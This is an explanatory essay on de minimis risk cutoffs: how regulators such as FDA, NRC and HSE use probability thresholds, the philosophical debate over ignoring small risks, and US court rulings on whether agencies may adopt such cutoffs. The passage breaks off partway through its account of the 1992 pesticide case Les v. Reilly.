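# De minimis risk thresholds and the screening out of "incredible" events

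## What a risk cutoff is and what it is used for

A risk cutoff is a probability, frequency or dose below which a regulator, designer or other decision maker disregards a hazard or treats it more lightly. Lawyers and risk analysts call a risk below the cutoff *de minimis*, after the Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Agencies in many countries apply cutoffs to chemicals in food and water, radiation, aircraft design and accidents at nuclear power stations. Most cutoffs are powers of ten. The most familiar is one in a million, which the Open University's *Communicating risk* compares to 30 seconds in a year.

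Food packaging is a simple example. Wrappers and processing equipment shed traces of their ingredients into food, and American law counts those traces as food additives, which normally need an extensive safety review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995) created an exemption for substances that make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of the diet, even if they have never been tested for toxicity. FDA used the distribution of potencies among 477 known animal carcinogens to work out the risk if an exempted substance later proved to be a carcinogen. It estimated that the upper-bound lifetime cancer risk would probably be below one in a million, even for someone who consumed the substance every day of their life. FDA stated that this estimate assumes the 477 chemicals are representative of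 all carcinogens, and that an untested compound is very unlikely to be both a carcinogen and far more potent than usual. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Threshold of regulation for substances used in food-contact articles* (2013) excludes substances already shown to cause cancer. The exemption is still in use, and FDA last updated its public list, *Threshold of Regulation (TOR) Exemptions*, in April 2026.

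The other case is an aircraft crashing into a nuclear reactor. NRC's *Aircraft Hazards* (2010) is a chapter of the plan that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) follow when they review licence applications. Under it, a plant need not be designed for aircraft crashes if the probability of a crash that releases radioactivity above the dose guidelines is less than about one in ten million per year. The figure concerns crashes with that consequence, not crashes as such. For aircraft passing overhead on an airway, the chapter suggests this estimate of the yearly chance of an impact:

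P = C × N × A / w

Here C is the crash rate per mile flown (the staff have used 4 in 10 billion for commercial aircraft), N is the number of flights per year, A is the effective area of the plant in square miles, and w is the width of the airway in miles. Suppose 100 flights a day use an airway ten miles wide that passes over a plant with an effective area of 0.01 square miles. The formula gives about 1.5 in 100 million per year, which is below the cutoff even without allowing for the chance that the building would withstand the impact.

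### Three jobs

The FDA's cutoff exempts a hazard from regulation. After a short review, the substance does not have to be listed as an additive, and the agency turns to other work. The NRC's cutoff only leaves an event out of the safety analysis. The applicant does not have to show that the plant would survive that event, but the reactor remains subject to all other reactor rules.

A cutoff can also end the duty to reduce a risk further. The 1992 revision of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed such a cutoff. Below an individual risk of death of one in a million per year, it would not be reasonable to consider further improvements that cost money, so long as existing precautions stayed in place. HSE's later *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* kept the number but softened its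 effect. Below it, HSE would not usually ask for more, but duty holders must still reduce risks wherever that is reasonably practicable. People who cite the cutoff tend to leave out this continuing duty.

The difference between these uses matters most when the risk estimate is wrong. Wrongly exempting a substance lets a weak poison into the food supply, probably in tiny amounts, but a mistaken omission from a safety analysis may leave a reactor with no defence against an event that can happen. A cutoff that is sensible for one use therefore needs a separate justification for another. An event left out of the main analysis may still need to be assessed. In a separate rule, the NRC classed the impact of a large commercial aircraft as outside the events a reactor must be designed for, but still required designers of new plants to assess it.

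### Negligible, acceptable and tolerable

HSE's 1992 text distinguishes three words that people use interchangeably. A *negligible* risk is one we might ignore. An *acceptable* risk is one we are prepared to take "pretty well as it is". A *tolerable* risk is one we live with in return for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly and expecting it to be reduced further where possible. British regulators express that expectation as a requirement to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

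HSE set the limit of tolerable risk at about 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public near a large industrial plant. Its "broadly acceptable" level is one in a million per year, a hundred times below the limit for the public. HSE described even this level as "not altogether negligible" because it is roughly the risk of electrocution at home. Its example of a risk that people do treat as negligible was lightning, at one in ten million per year. Citing HSE to call a one-in-a-million annual risk negligible therefore overstates its position.

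### Units

A probability without a unit of exposure says very little. Cancer regulators usually count per lifetime, by convention 70 years, or per working life of 45 years. Safety regulators count per year. To convert, divide or multiply by the number of years, which is accurate enough while the total stays small. (The exact lifetime figure for an annual probability a over T years is 1 − (1 − a)^T.)

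A risk of one in a million over 70 years is about 1.4 in 100 million per year. HSE's figure, one in a million per year, comes to about 1 in 14,000 over 70 years. The two "one in a million" standards therefore differ by a factor of 70. The difference between a total risk and its annual equivalent grows with the period covered. An NRC rule on the disposal of nuclear waste, *Limits on performance assessments*, required analysts to leave out anything with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring within 10,000 years. That is one in 100 million per year, 100 times lower than HSE's figure. *Are there limits on what DOE must consider in the performance assessments?*, in the online edition of the US federal regulations (eCFR), states the same limit as an annual figure.

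An annual risk figure is sometimes only an average over many years and does not match the risk in any actual year. HSE pointed out that the extra cancer risk to radiation workers is close to zero for the first 10 to 20 years and peaks long after exposure has stopped.

*Per reactor-year* means per reactor, per year of operation. If an event has a probability of one in ten million per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such event among 400 reactors running for 40 years (16,000 reactor-years) is about 1 in 600.

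In aviation, the usual cutoff is one in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition that could be fatal. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all aircraft systems together, divided among an assumed 100 such conditions. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company that reproduces the European rules, gives one in a billion per flight hour as the approximate meaning of "extremely improbable". At that rate, an aeroplane flying 3,000 hours a year would have about a 3 in a million chance per year of experiencing a given condition.

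*Per demand* applies to equipment that is mostly on standby, such as a backup generator. If the generator fails to start once in every 100 attempts, its failure probability is 0.01 per demand. Comparing this with an annual cutoff requires multiplying it by the number of demands per year. If the generator is needed once every ten years, it will fail to start about once in 1,000 years.

### One person and a population

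Even with the unit right, a figure for one person leaves open how many people will come to harm. If 1,000 people live near a plant and each bears a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, the expected number of cancers is 0.001. If an ingredient of packaging puts the same risk on 330 million people, the expected number is 330 over a lifetime, or nearly five a year. (FDA's one in a million is an upper bound, and applies only if the substance turns out to be a carcinogen at all, so the real number could well be zero.)

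Regulators have sometimes accepted a high individual risk because the expected harm to the whole population was small. The National Academies Press' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* records that American regulators considered an individual lifetime risk as high as 1 in 1,000 from benzene tolerable where the number of extra cancers in the whole population was insignificant. This approach limits total cancers but may not adequately protect the few people who live closest to the source.

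A risk can fall below a cutoff on average and still warrant action. In the late 1990s, the average annual risk of death to the public from the use of gas in Great Britain was 1 in 1,510,000, which is below the cutoff used by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In a population of some 57 million, that still meant about 38 deaths a year. Some people faced a higher risk than the average, often young tenants whose landlords had skipped simple safety checks. HSE responded with enforcement and a publicity campaign despite the low average.

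### Events, sequences and the design basis

The aircraft calculation above is a small part of a *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), a model that lists the ways an accident could unfold, estimates the frequency and consequences of each, and adds them up. Each way is called an *event sequence* and consists of an initiating event followed by the successes and failures of the systems that should contain it. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generator fails in 1 in 100 cases, and a further cooling system fails in 1 in 1,000. The sequence in which all three go wrong has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 5 in 10 million per year.

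This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, given what came before. HSE was most concerned about human actions that disable several protections at once. Its example was Three Mile Island, where operators misread the signals and suspended the emergency cooling.

The results can also be imprecise. The NRC estimated how often an aircraft crash would drain the pool in which a reactor stores its spent fuel. It took the chance of a large aircraft penetrating six feet of reinforced concrete as 0.32 and assumed that half of crashes would do enough damage to uncover the fuel. The mean estimate was 2.9 in a billion per year, with a range from about 0.01 to 43 in a billion, a spread of more than four thousandfold.

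*Core damage frequency* is the combined frequency, per reactor-year, of all accident sequences that seriously damage the fuel. In *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, White (2024) writes that the NRC has used such measures for decades to inform its decisions without making them formal requirements, though its staff were then drafting a rule for advanced reactors that would change this.

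Reactor licensing developed around a different idea, the *design basis*, which is the set of events that a plant must withstand under conservative rules. White calls such rules deterministic because they assess safety without regard to how probable an event is. Probability enters earlier, when someone decides which events belong in the set. An early version of the NRC review plan included accidents at nearby industrial sites if the probability of excessive radiation doses, realistically estimated, was above roughly one in ten million per year. The same passage noted that it is difficult to assign precise values to such probabilities. An event more severe or less likely than those in the set is a *beyond-design-basis* event, and one that designers or regulators regard as too improbable to consider at all is an *incredible* event.

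### Cutoffs in use

The table lists eight cutoffs. The third column gives each as an approximate annual figure, assuming a 70-year lifetime, a 45-year working life and 3,000 flight hours a year for an aeroplane.

| Body and subject | Cutoff and unit | Per year, roughly | Job | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, traces from food packaging | Cancer: 1 in 1 million per lifetime, at 0.5 parts per billion of the diet | 1 in 70 million | Exempts from regulation | FDA |
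| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), carcinogens | Cancer: 1 in 1 million per lifetime | 1 in 70 million | Exempts, in practice | National Academies Press |
| World Health Organization, drinking water | Cancer: 1 in 100,000 per lifetime | 1 in 7 million | Ends further reduction | National Academies Press |
| US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), workplace carcinogens | Cancer: 1 in 1,000 per working life | 1 in 45,000 | Ends further reduction, in practice | National Academies Press |
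| HSE, industrial hazards | Death of an individual: 1 in 1 million per year | 1 in 1 million | Ends most regulatory pressure for reduction | HSE |
| NRC, aircraft crashes on reactors | Release above dose guidelines: 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in 10 million | Leaves event out of the design basis | NRC |
| EPA, nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain | Event or process: 1 in 100 million per year | 1 in 100 million | Leaves event out of the analysis | eCFR |
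| European Union Aviation Safety Agency, large aeroplanes | Catastrophic failure condition: 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | 1 in 330,000 per aeroplane | Ends further reduction | Sassofia |

The figures in the annual column share a scale but are not comparable. Four rows give the chance that one person gets cancer, HSE's gives the chance that one person dies, and the last three give the chance of an event that might kill nobody or many people. OSHA's figure is also a poor guide to which risks people consider trivial. The agency had not regulated below it, largely because of what was technically feasible, and it described the remaining risks as acceptable, never as insignificant. Aviation designers cannot rely on the probability figure alone, because they must also assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however improbable that is.

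### The steps in setting or judging a cutoff

Somebody who has to set a cutoff, or to judge an argument that relies on one, has roughly the following work to do.

1. Name the job. Is the cutoff there to exempt a hazard, to end the reduction of a risk, or to leave an event out of an analysis?
2. Ask whether it is right to disregard small probabilities in this case, and whether the statute allows it. The National Academy of Engineering's *De Minimis Risk and Conflicting Social Objectives* (1986) saw part of the appeal in avoiding trade-offs between risk and cost that certain laws prohibit, which is a reason to read the law closely.
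3. Fix the quantity: harm or event, one person or a population, and the unit of exposure.
4. Choose the number, and decide whether it should be lower where the possible harm is larger.
5. Define the events before estimating them, so that nobody gets a hazard under the line by cutting it into small pieces. Then screen them against the criterion and record the reasons.
6. Add up everything that fell below the line, and check that the total is small as well.
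7. Compare the cutoff with the likely error in the estimate, including the chance that the analysis has missed a scenario altogether.
8. Decide what people must still do about events below the line, and what new evidence would reopen the question.

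## Whether small probabilities may be ignored at all

A de minimis cutoff turns the common habit of ignoring small risks into a rule. Philosophers and risk analysts disagree about whether anything beyond convenience justifies that rule. Some objections apply only to a theory of how a perfectly rational person would choose, while others apply to any agency that uses a cutoff.

### The case for a cutoff

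The practical argument for ignoring small risks is that time and money are limited, and an agency that studies every hazard in full has less of both for the large ones. The National Academy of Engineering added that a policy of disregarding small risks might push regulators to re-examine why they worry about some hazards and overlook others.

Analysts cannot examine every possibility. Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007) gives the example of estimating how the risk of cancer rises with the dose of a chemical. Infinitely many curves could describe that relationship, and a reasonable analyst would give a very large number of them some small probability. Nobody can work through them all, so the analyst has to drop the least likely.

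A cutoff can give the same answer as a full cost-benefit analysis without the need to do one. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, credit this point to Mumpower (1986). The answers match if the smallest risks cost so much more to remove than larger ones that the analysis would leave them alone. This depends entirely on the costs, however, and Mumpower also observed that a tiny risk can still be worth removing.

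Adler's analysis makes it possible to work out what a decision maker gives up by ignoring an outcome. Let O be a bad outcome with probability p under some policy. The expected value of the policy is:

V = p × V(if O happens) + (1 − p) × V(if O does not happen)

In an expected-value calculation, an outcome counts for less as its probability falls, but there is no threshold below which it is treated differently. Ignoring the outcome means valuing the policy as if the outcome could not happen. The resulting error is the outcome's probability multiplied by the difference between the policy's value with and without it, so the error depends on how bad the outcome is as well as how unlikely. At a probability of one in ten million, ignoring an accident that would kill 100 people leaves out 0.00001 expected deaths, while ignoring one that would kill ten million people leaves out one expected death.

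Adler considers moral theories based on welfare, health, rights and terms everyone could agree to, and concludes that none of them would lead an ideally rational and conscientious official to use a cutoff. He leaves open a defence of cutoffs as shortcuts for officials with limited time and information, but argues that nobody has worked out how to tell which shortcuts save enough effort to justify their mistakes.

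### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Some philosophers think that even an ideal decision maker should sometimes ignore small probabilities. This conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, which weights every possible outcome by its probability. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines a stranger who demands his wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war that would kill billions if he refuses. If there is a one in a billion chance that the threat is genuine, keeping the wallet leads to several expected deaths, so under the theory he should hand it over. Even if the probability is lower, a fuller count of the losses, including future generations, can raise the stakes enough to give the same result.

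He adds a more ordinary case. Many people would refuse to kill an innocent person to spare any number of others a mild headache. The same people would drive to a pharmacy to get a friend painkillers, at a tiny risk of killing somebody on the road. If every headache counts equally, expected utility theory can account for the refusal only by treating a death as infinitely bad. Any chance of a death is then infinitely bad too, so nobody should make the drive.

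A cutoff removes both difficulties. The decision maker picks a probability threshold, deletes every outcome below it, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and then chooses as the standard theory prescribes.

This is a weak argument for a regulator's cutoff. The NRC's estimate of aircraft crashes rests on crash rates and flight counts, not a stranger's word, and the harm from one crash is limited. If a regulator had good evidence of a one-in-a-billion chance of billions of deaths, ignoring it would look reckless. Smith himself notes that accepting such a theory does not commit anyone to using cutoffs in risk management.

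### Where to draw the line

Anyone who accepts a cutoff has to say where to set it. Lundgren and Stefánsson recount that the philosopher Peterson examined three answers in 2002 and rejected them all.

One proposal is to ignore any risk up to a fixed level, such as a lifetime risk of one in a million. Peterson asked why anyone should ignore that risk but not a risk of 1.00001 in a million. His objection shows that the cutoff is a convention, which is a problem if it is supposed to mark a real moral boundary. This matters much less to a regulator, who needs a figure that other people can check and can use a conventional one, as with speed limits.

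Another answer is to ignore any man-made risk no larger than its natural counterpart. But some natural risks are serious, such as the risk from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Some man-made risks also have no natural counterpart. And the fact that a risk occurs naturally does not show that anyone ought to accept more of it.

The remaining proposal was to ignore a risk if nobody could establish afterwards whether it had caused harm. Peterson answered it with an example from the philosopher Hansson, in which three substances each raise the probability of death by half a percentage point:

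| Substance | Risk of death without exposure | Risk with exposure | Deaths among 1,000 people exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 0% | 0.5% | 5 instead of 0 |
| B | 1% | 1.5% | 15 instead of 10 |
| C | 10% | 10.5% | 105 instead of 100 |

Suppose substances A, B and C each kill five people in groups of the same size. Investigators could identify every victim of A. With B, they could work out that the substance caused about five of the 15 deaths, but not which five. They could not tell the deaths from C apart from random variation, since chance alone would shift the total by more than five in most groups of this size. A regulator who ignored undetectable harm would act against A and leave C alone, though it is just as deadly. An agency makes this mistake whenever it treats a study too small to detect an effect as proof of safety.

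Peterson himself thought the limit was vague. He wrote that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible, while people have argued for years about one in a million because it lies near the limit. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague limit has to depend on how many people bear the risk. In a population of 100, a lifetime risk of death of 1 in 10,000 means a 1% chance that one person dies. In an imaginary population of 100 billion billion, a risk of one in a trillion per person would mean 100 million deaths.

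### One town or the whole country

Once the limit depends on population, somebody has to decide which population to count. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that every choice fails.

Suppose a rule treats a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death as negligible when it falls on no more than 10,000 people. A chemical in the water supply puts that risk on everyone in 1,000 towns, each with 10,000 residents. Each town council finds about a 1% chance that any of its residents will die, and ignores the risk as the rule allows. But across all 10 million people, the expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

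Lundgren and Stefánsson think that nobody has the information needed to apply the cutoff to the whole population at once, which would be the obvious remedy. The regulator would have to consider everyone who will ever be exposed to the chemical, along with the other chemicals that people can be expected to introduce in the meantime. A cutoff that requires this much information no longer saves effort, which was the main reason for having one. And if regulators may choose freely between applying the cutoff to individuals and applying it to the whole population, the same risk can count as both negligible and not negligible.

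The argument about single towns is a serious problem for regulators, because agencies often assess one site, product or exposure at a time. A 1986 National Academies Press volume similarly advised that any definition of a de minimis risk should allow for multiple sources. The argument about the whole population is weaker, because an agency can choose a workable scope, such as everyone now living in the country, and check the total number of expected deaths as well as the risk to each person. This is only an approximation, which is a defect in a theory of rational choice but normal for a rule of thumb.

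Comparing costs with benefits avoids the problem. Suppose that each town could remove the chemical for $20,000 and valued preventing a death at $6 million, a figure Adler uses in an example. Preventing each town's 0.01 expected deaths would be worth $60,000, so each should pay. A national government would reach the same answer, because it would multiply both the cost and the benefit by 1,000. A council might still be right to use the cutoff if studying the risk would cost $100,000, but a national agency could do that study once for all 1,000 towns. A cutoff that makes sense for one town can therefore be a mistake for the agency that oversees all of them.

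In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, the risk analysts Aven and Seif (2022) responded that most of the debate had treated risk purely as a matter of probability, and they also considered views of risk that centre on uncertainty. They defended the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (quoted by their critics Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022). The title of the critics' paper, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, suggests one possible repair, which is to use a cutoff only where the knowledge behind the probability is strong.

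Two probabilities can be equal even though one rests on much better evidence. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin known only to have either two heads or two tails. Lundgren and Stefánsson argued in 2020 that their dilemma returns at every level of confidence for which somebody sets a threshold. The example of the towns supports them, because the expected number of deaths would still be ten even if scientists knew beyond doubt that the risk was one in a million per person. Strong evidence makes the estimate less likely to be wrong, but that is a separate problem.

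### Treating a small risk as zero

Lundgren and Stefánsson have a separate objection to rules that drop a small risk from consideration entirely. In their example, a risk analyst ranks two playground paints purely by their effect on health. The paints are identical, except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child visits the playground is below the cutoff, the analyst must rank the paints as equal. Yet the safer paint is at least as good in every situation and better in one. Decision theorists say it *dominates* the other paint, and most of them would reject a rule that ranks the two as equal.

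For regulators, this objection matters little if the duty to reduce risk continues below the cutoff, as it does under HSE's. It matters more for an outright exemption, which gives a manufacturer no regulatory reason to choose the safer of two otherwise equally good materials. An agency can deal with most of the problem by requiring cheap precautions both above and below the cutoff.

### Ignoring what would be abnormal

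Smith's main objection to probability cutoffs is that whether a risk falls below the cutoff can depend on how someone describes the outcomes. Suppose that one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, half of it blue and half brown, and that the cutoff is 1 in 15,000. A homeowner who plans to drill into a wall and lists the two types separately finds a risk of 1 in 20,000 for each and may ignore both. If the homeowner lists them together, the risk is 1 in 10,000 and has to be considered. If the homeowner described the dust in enough detail, every possible result of drilling would fall below the cutoff, leaving nothing to evaluate. Regulators face the same problem when an analyst splits one accident into many sequences.

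He also objects that a cutoff permits some small risks that are wrong to impose. If an innocent person dies when one marked lottery ticket is drawn, enough tickets would make the risk of death lower than on a drive to the pharmacy, so a probability cutoff that allows the drive also allows the lottery. Most people would make the drive but would never run the lottery. Adler has a similar example, in which somebody plays Russian roulette on another person for thrills, using a bomb with a one in ten million chance of exploding. If the bomb goes off, the victim has surely been wronged, however small the chance was.

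Smith proposes ignoring *abnormal* outcomes instead of improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes but takes an hour needs one, such as a breakdown, while a poker opponent's better hand does not. He calls risk measured by abnormality *normic* risk. Abnormality determines which outcomes a person must consider, and probability then determines how much weight each gets.

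This deals with both problems. "Blue or brown asbestos" is exactly as abnormal as whichever type would need less explanation, so dividing a normal outcome into parts can never make every part abnormal. In a lottery, one ticket has to be drawn and each is as normal as any other, so nobody may ignore the possibility that the marked ticket will be drawn.

Normic risks do not accumulate, however, and Smith acknowledges that this causes problems. He describes a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so each failure would be abnormal, and on his theory the collapse is no less abnormal than the failure of a single support. A prospective tenant may therefore be allowed to ignore the risk of collapse, even though its probability would be about 18% if each support had a 1 in 100 chance of failing.

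Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, argued that the playground example works equally well against the normic version if the children's condition is abnormal instead of rare. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, proposed breaking ties by ordinary expected utility, which favors the safer paint. This works only for exact ties. If the riskier paint cost a penny less, a buyer who ignored the abnormal outcome would still be entitled to choose it.

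Their other objections concern abnormal outcomes that clearly matter. Addison's disease and hypothyroidism are abnormal, but they are cheap to treat and can kill if untreated. Extreme levels of radon are more abnormal than ordinary levels and also more dangerous, so a normic threshold could exclude the worst cases. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence, so a patient's symptoms make a disease less abnormal. Knowing that radon levels are low on average does not make a high level abnormal, but a thorough test that found no radiation would.

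He accepts that his theory permits people to ignore some extremely severe outcomes, and he thinks this is correct. For example, a shopper choosing between two supermarkets need not consider that the route to one passes diplomatic buildings, where a collision with an envoy's car might disrupt negotiations and lead to nuclear war.

The normic view, which lets a decision maker ignore events that would need a special explanation, is reasonable advice for a shopper but a poor basis for a safety regulator. Engineers test the components of a reactor so thoroughly that any failure needs a special explanation. The normic view could therefore justify leaving those failures out of the analysis, however many reactors were running. Lundgren and Stefánsson also complain that the theory does not tell a decision maker where to set the threshold. Smith replies that making decisions easier was never his main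 aim, so his theory offers little help to someone who needs a working cutoff.

### Cutoffs as rules of thumb

A regulator can defend a cutoff as a rule of thumb without claiming that small risks do not matter. Such a rule need not be right in every case, so it can be justified even if its number is arbitrary and it sometimes treats two nearly identical paints differently. But it must stop analysts from splitting a hazard into parts that each fall below the cutoff, and it must keep the total harm small. Failing to do either could kill many people.

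A cutoff for ignoring small risks has to allow for cases in which a small risk brings almost no benefit. In one of Adler's examples, a factory uses a polluting process that saves $70 million a year over a cleaner one but is expected to cause ten more deaths, a harm of $60 million at $6 million per death. Individual risks are as high as 1 in 10,000. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed would require much larger benefits to justify the process. If the risks fell a hundredfold and the savings stayed the same, the process might be acceptable, since the benefits would be more than 100 times the harm. But if the savings also fell a hundredfold, to $700,000, the process would be as hard to justify as before, even though nobody would face a risk above one in a million. A cutoff based only on the risk to each person cannot distinguish between these two cases.

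Adler also considers the argument that a fixed number would help when officials do not do what they should, because courts and the public may find it easier to hold an agency to a definite line than to a vague duty to weigh everything. But he doubts that compliance would be easy to check, because an agency's claim that a risk is below the line depends on a risk assessment that other experts can dispute.

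## Checking whether the law permits a cutoff

A regulator may have good reasons for a cutoff but lack the legal power to use one. American agencies get their powers from statutes, and Congress has sometimes required them to act on every risk of a certain kind, however small. Courts have approved some cutoffs, struck down others, and once stopped an agency from regulating a risk that it had not shown to be large enough. These rulings have usually depended more on the wording of the statute than on the size of the risk.

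### Trivial gains and costly ones

The leading American case concerned air pollution. In 1977 Congress required permits for new plants in clean-air areas if they could emit more than 100 tons of a pollutant a year, or 250 tons for some kinds of plant. EPA calculated these amounts as if the plants had no pollution controls, so a large high school's heating plant could count as a major source even if it actually emitted less than one ton. EPA then tried to reduce the burden by exempting sources from most of the review if they emitted less than 50 tons after controls. It argued that handling about 2,400 such applications would cost far more than the small cut in pollution was worth.

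In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both the calculation and the exemption. Judge Harold Leventhal set out when an agency may create an exemption that Congress did not write. It may do so out of necessity, when it lacks the money, time or staff to do what the statute demands, but an agency that only predicts such trouble has an especially heavy burden of proof. It may also do so under the de minimis doctrine, when "the burdens of regulation yield a gain of trivial or no value". Leventhal thought that most regulatory statutes leave room for this doctrine. But an agency cannot use it when regulation would do some good and the agency merely thinks it too expensive, because an exemption on that ground requires a statute that lets the agency weigh costs against benefits.

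This means an agency that relies on implied power cannot use one of the better arguments for cutoffs, that very small risks usually cost too much to remove.

EPA later relied on the doctrine to exempt most farms from reporting hazardous gases from animal waste, as *When the Exemption Becomes the Rule* (2020) recounts. The D.C. Circuit struck down that exemption in 2017 because the reports had some use. The article argues that arguments about excessive regulation distract from the harm an agency can do by removing a requirement.

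The D.C. Circuit's *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979) shows the doctrine working in a regulator's favour. FDA had banned plastic drink bottles made with acrylonitrile because traces of the chemical would pass into the drink, which made it a food additive that nobody had shown to be safe. Tests that could detect 10 parts per billion found none from the newest bottle, but FDA projected from older bottles that some must still pass into the drink. Its commissioner also suggested that any migration at all was enough to make the chemical a food additive, and by the laws of physics any two substances in contact exchange a few molecules.

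Leventhal, writing again for the court, held that Congress could not have meant a single molecule to count. The commissioner had to find with a fair degree of confidence that more than an insignificant amount reached the food, and could disregard an amount too small to raise any concern about health. The court sent the case back to him. FDA could still apply the definition literally, and had to give reasons only if it made an exception. It based its 1995 exemption for food packaging on this ruling.

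### "Safe" does not mean free of risk

The Benzene decision of 1980 made a cutoff compulsory. OSHA had reduced the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. High exposures were known to cause leukaemia, but OSHA had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million had ever done so. Its policy was to presume that a carcinogen has no safe level and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

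The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four justices reasoned that the statute allowed only standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, that a workplace can be safe without being free of all risk, and that OSHA therefore had to find a significant risk before setting a standard. Three of them added that OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not, but did not need anything close to scientific certainty. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit because he thought Congress had handed the agency a choice that Congress should have made itself.

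The same three justices gave two examples. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well see significant risk in a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour. OSHA built its practice on the second figure. The first is less helpful than it looks because it is the risk per drink, and someone who takes five drinks a day for 70 years would run a total risk of about 1 in 8,000.

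The Clean Air Act required EPA to control dangerous pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". For vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastics, EPA had set the limit at what the best available technology could achieve, without deciding whether that level was safe. The D.C. Circuit's 1987 decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* relied partly on an answer from EPA's lawyer. When a judge asked about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the lawyer agreed that EPA could set the limit at 99 if going lower would cost far too much.

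The judges told EPA to decide first what level is safe, considering only health. EPA could then consider cost and feasibility when it set an extra margin of safety. The judges cited the Benzene decision to show that a safe level may still carry some risk. According to the National Academies Press, EPA responded by treating a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person as possibly acceptable, and then aiming to bring as many people as it could below 1 in a million. A statute that requires safety but gives no number can therefore support a cutoff, provided that the agency defends the cutoff as a judgment about health.

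### A clause that left no room

The Delaney Clause is much stricter. Congress added versions of it to the food and drug laws for food additives, colourings and drugs given to farm animals. Each forbids approval of a substance found to cause cancer in people or animals.

*Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (Cooper 1985), by FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, describes how the agency gradually worked around the clause. It began with farm animals, where Congress allowed a carcinogenic drug if no residue was found in the meat. No test can prove a complete absence, so FDA proposed to accept tests just sensitive enough to find a residue that would pose a lifetime risk of one in a million. FDA then considered a hair dye containing lead acetate. Lead had caused cancer in animal feeding studies, but only about half a microgram per application passed through the skin, compared with 35 micrograms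 or more already in the blood. FDA decided that feeding studies were not an "appropriate" test for a hair dye. It also approved colourings that contained a carcinogenic impurity but had not themselves caused cancer in tests.

In each of these cases FDA could point to a word or a definition that left it some choice. In 1986 it went further and approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although it had concluded that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Scientists had put the lifetime risk to a user at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. FDA claimed an inherent power to ignore risks below one in a million.

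The D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) barred both dyes. The court assumed that the estimates were right and agreed that the risks were trivial. Even the riskier dye posed one-ninth the risk of eating one peanut every 250 days, if the peanut contained the permitted level of a natural mould toxin. The judges still ruled against FDA, "with some reluctance", because of how Congress had written the law. For other hazards, the statute required FDA to consider exposure, cumulative effects and other factors, but for carcinogens it provided only that a colouring found to induce cancer "shall not be listed". A House committee had also rejected scientists' requests for power to permit minute amounts.

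FDA also could not rely on the usual justification for a cutoff, that it saves effort, because it had already paid for the animal tests and then had to pay for a risk assessment to use the exception. The judges did see a drawback in the strict rule. A manufacturer that could not use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to a poisonous one with a risk of 1 in 10 million, which the law would allow. They thought Congress might have accepted this because it feared cancer, saw little value in colourings and expected agencies to return to Congress if the science changed.

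FDA had cited *Monsanto* in its defence. The judges replied that nothing in that opinion suggested anyone thought acrylonitrile was a carcinogen. But Cooper, who had represented FDA in that case, says the agency had already concluded that the chemical probably caused cancer in rats. His account makes *Monsanto* a less clear precedent, but the two rulings are still consistent. An agency may decide that a trace is too small to count as an additive, but it has no discretion once it has found that an additive causes cancer. FDA's packaging exemption excludes known carcinogens for this reason.

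The clause still applies to colourings. In January 2025 FDA withdrew approval of Red No. 3 in food and swallowed drugs because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, while stating that the mechanism does not occur in humans. The Justice Department (1995) advised that, under the exception for farm animals, FDA could not declare "no residue" when a test had detected one, however insignificant the risk.

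### Pesticides and the 1996 reform

EPA made the same argument for pesticides and lost in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The law let EPA allow a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops, and residues could remain in processed food as long as they were no more concentrated than the limit for the raw crop. If processing concentrated them above that limit, as drying grapes into raisins may, the residues became food additives and the Delaney Clause applied. In 1988 EPA found that benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin caused cancer, but it kept its permissions for them in place because it considered the risk de minimis.

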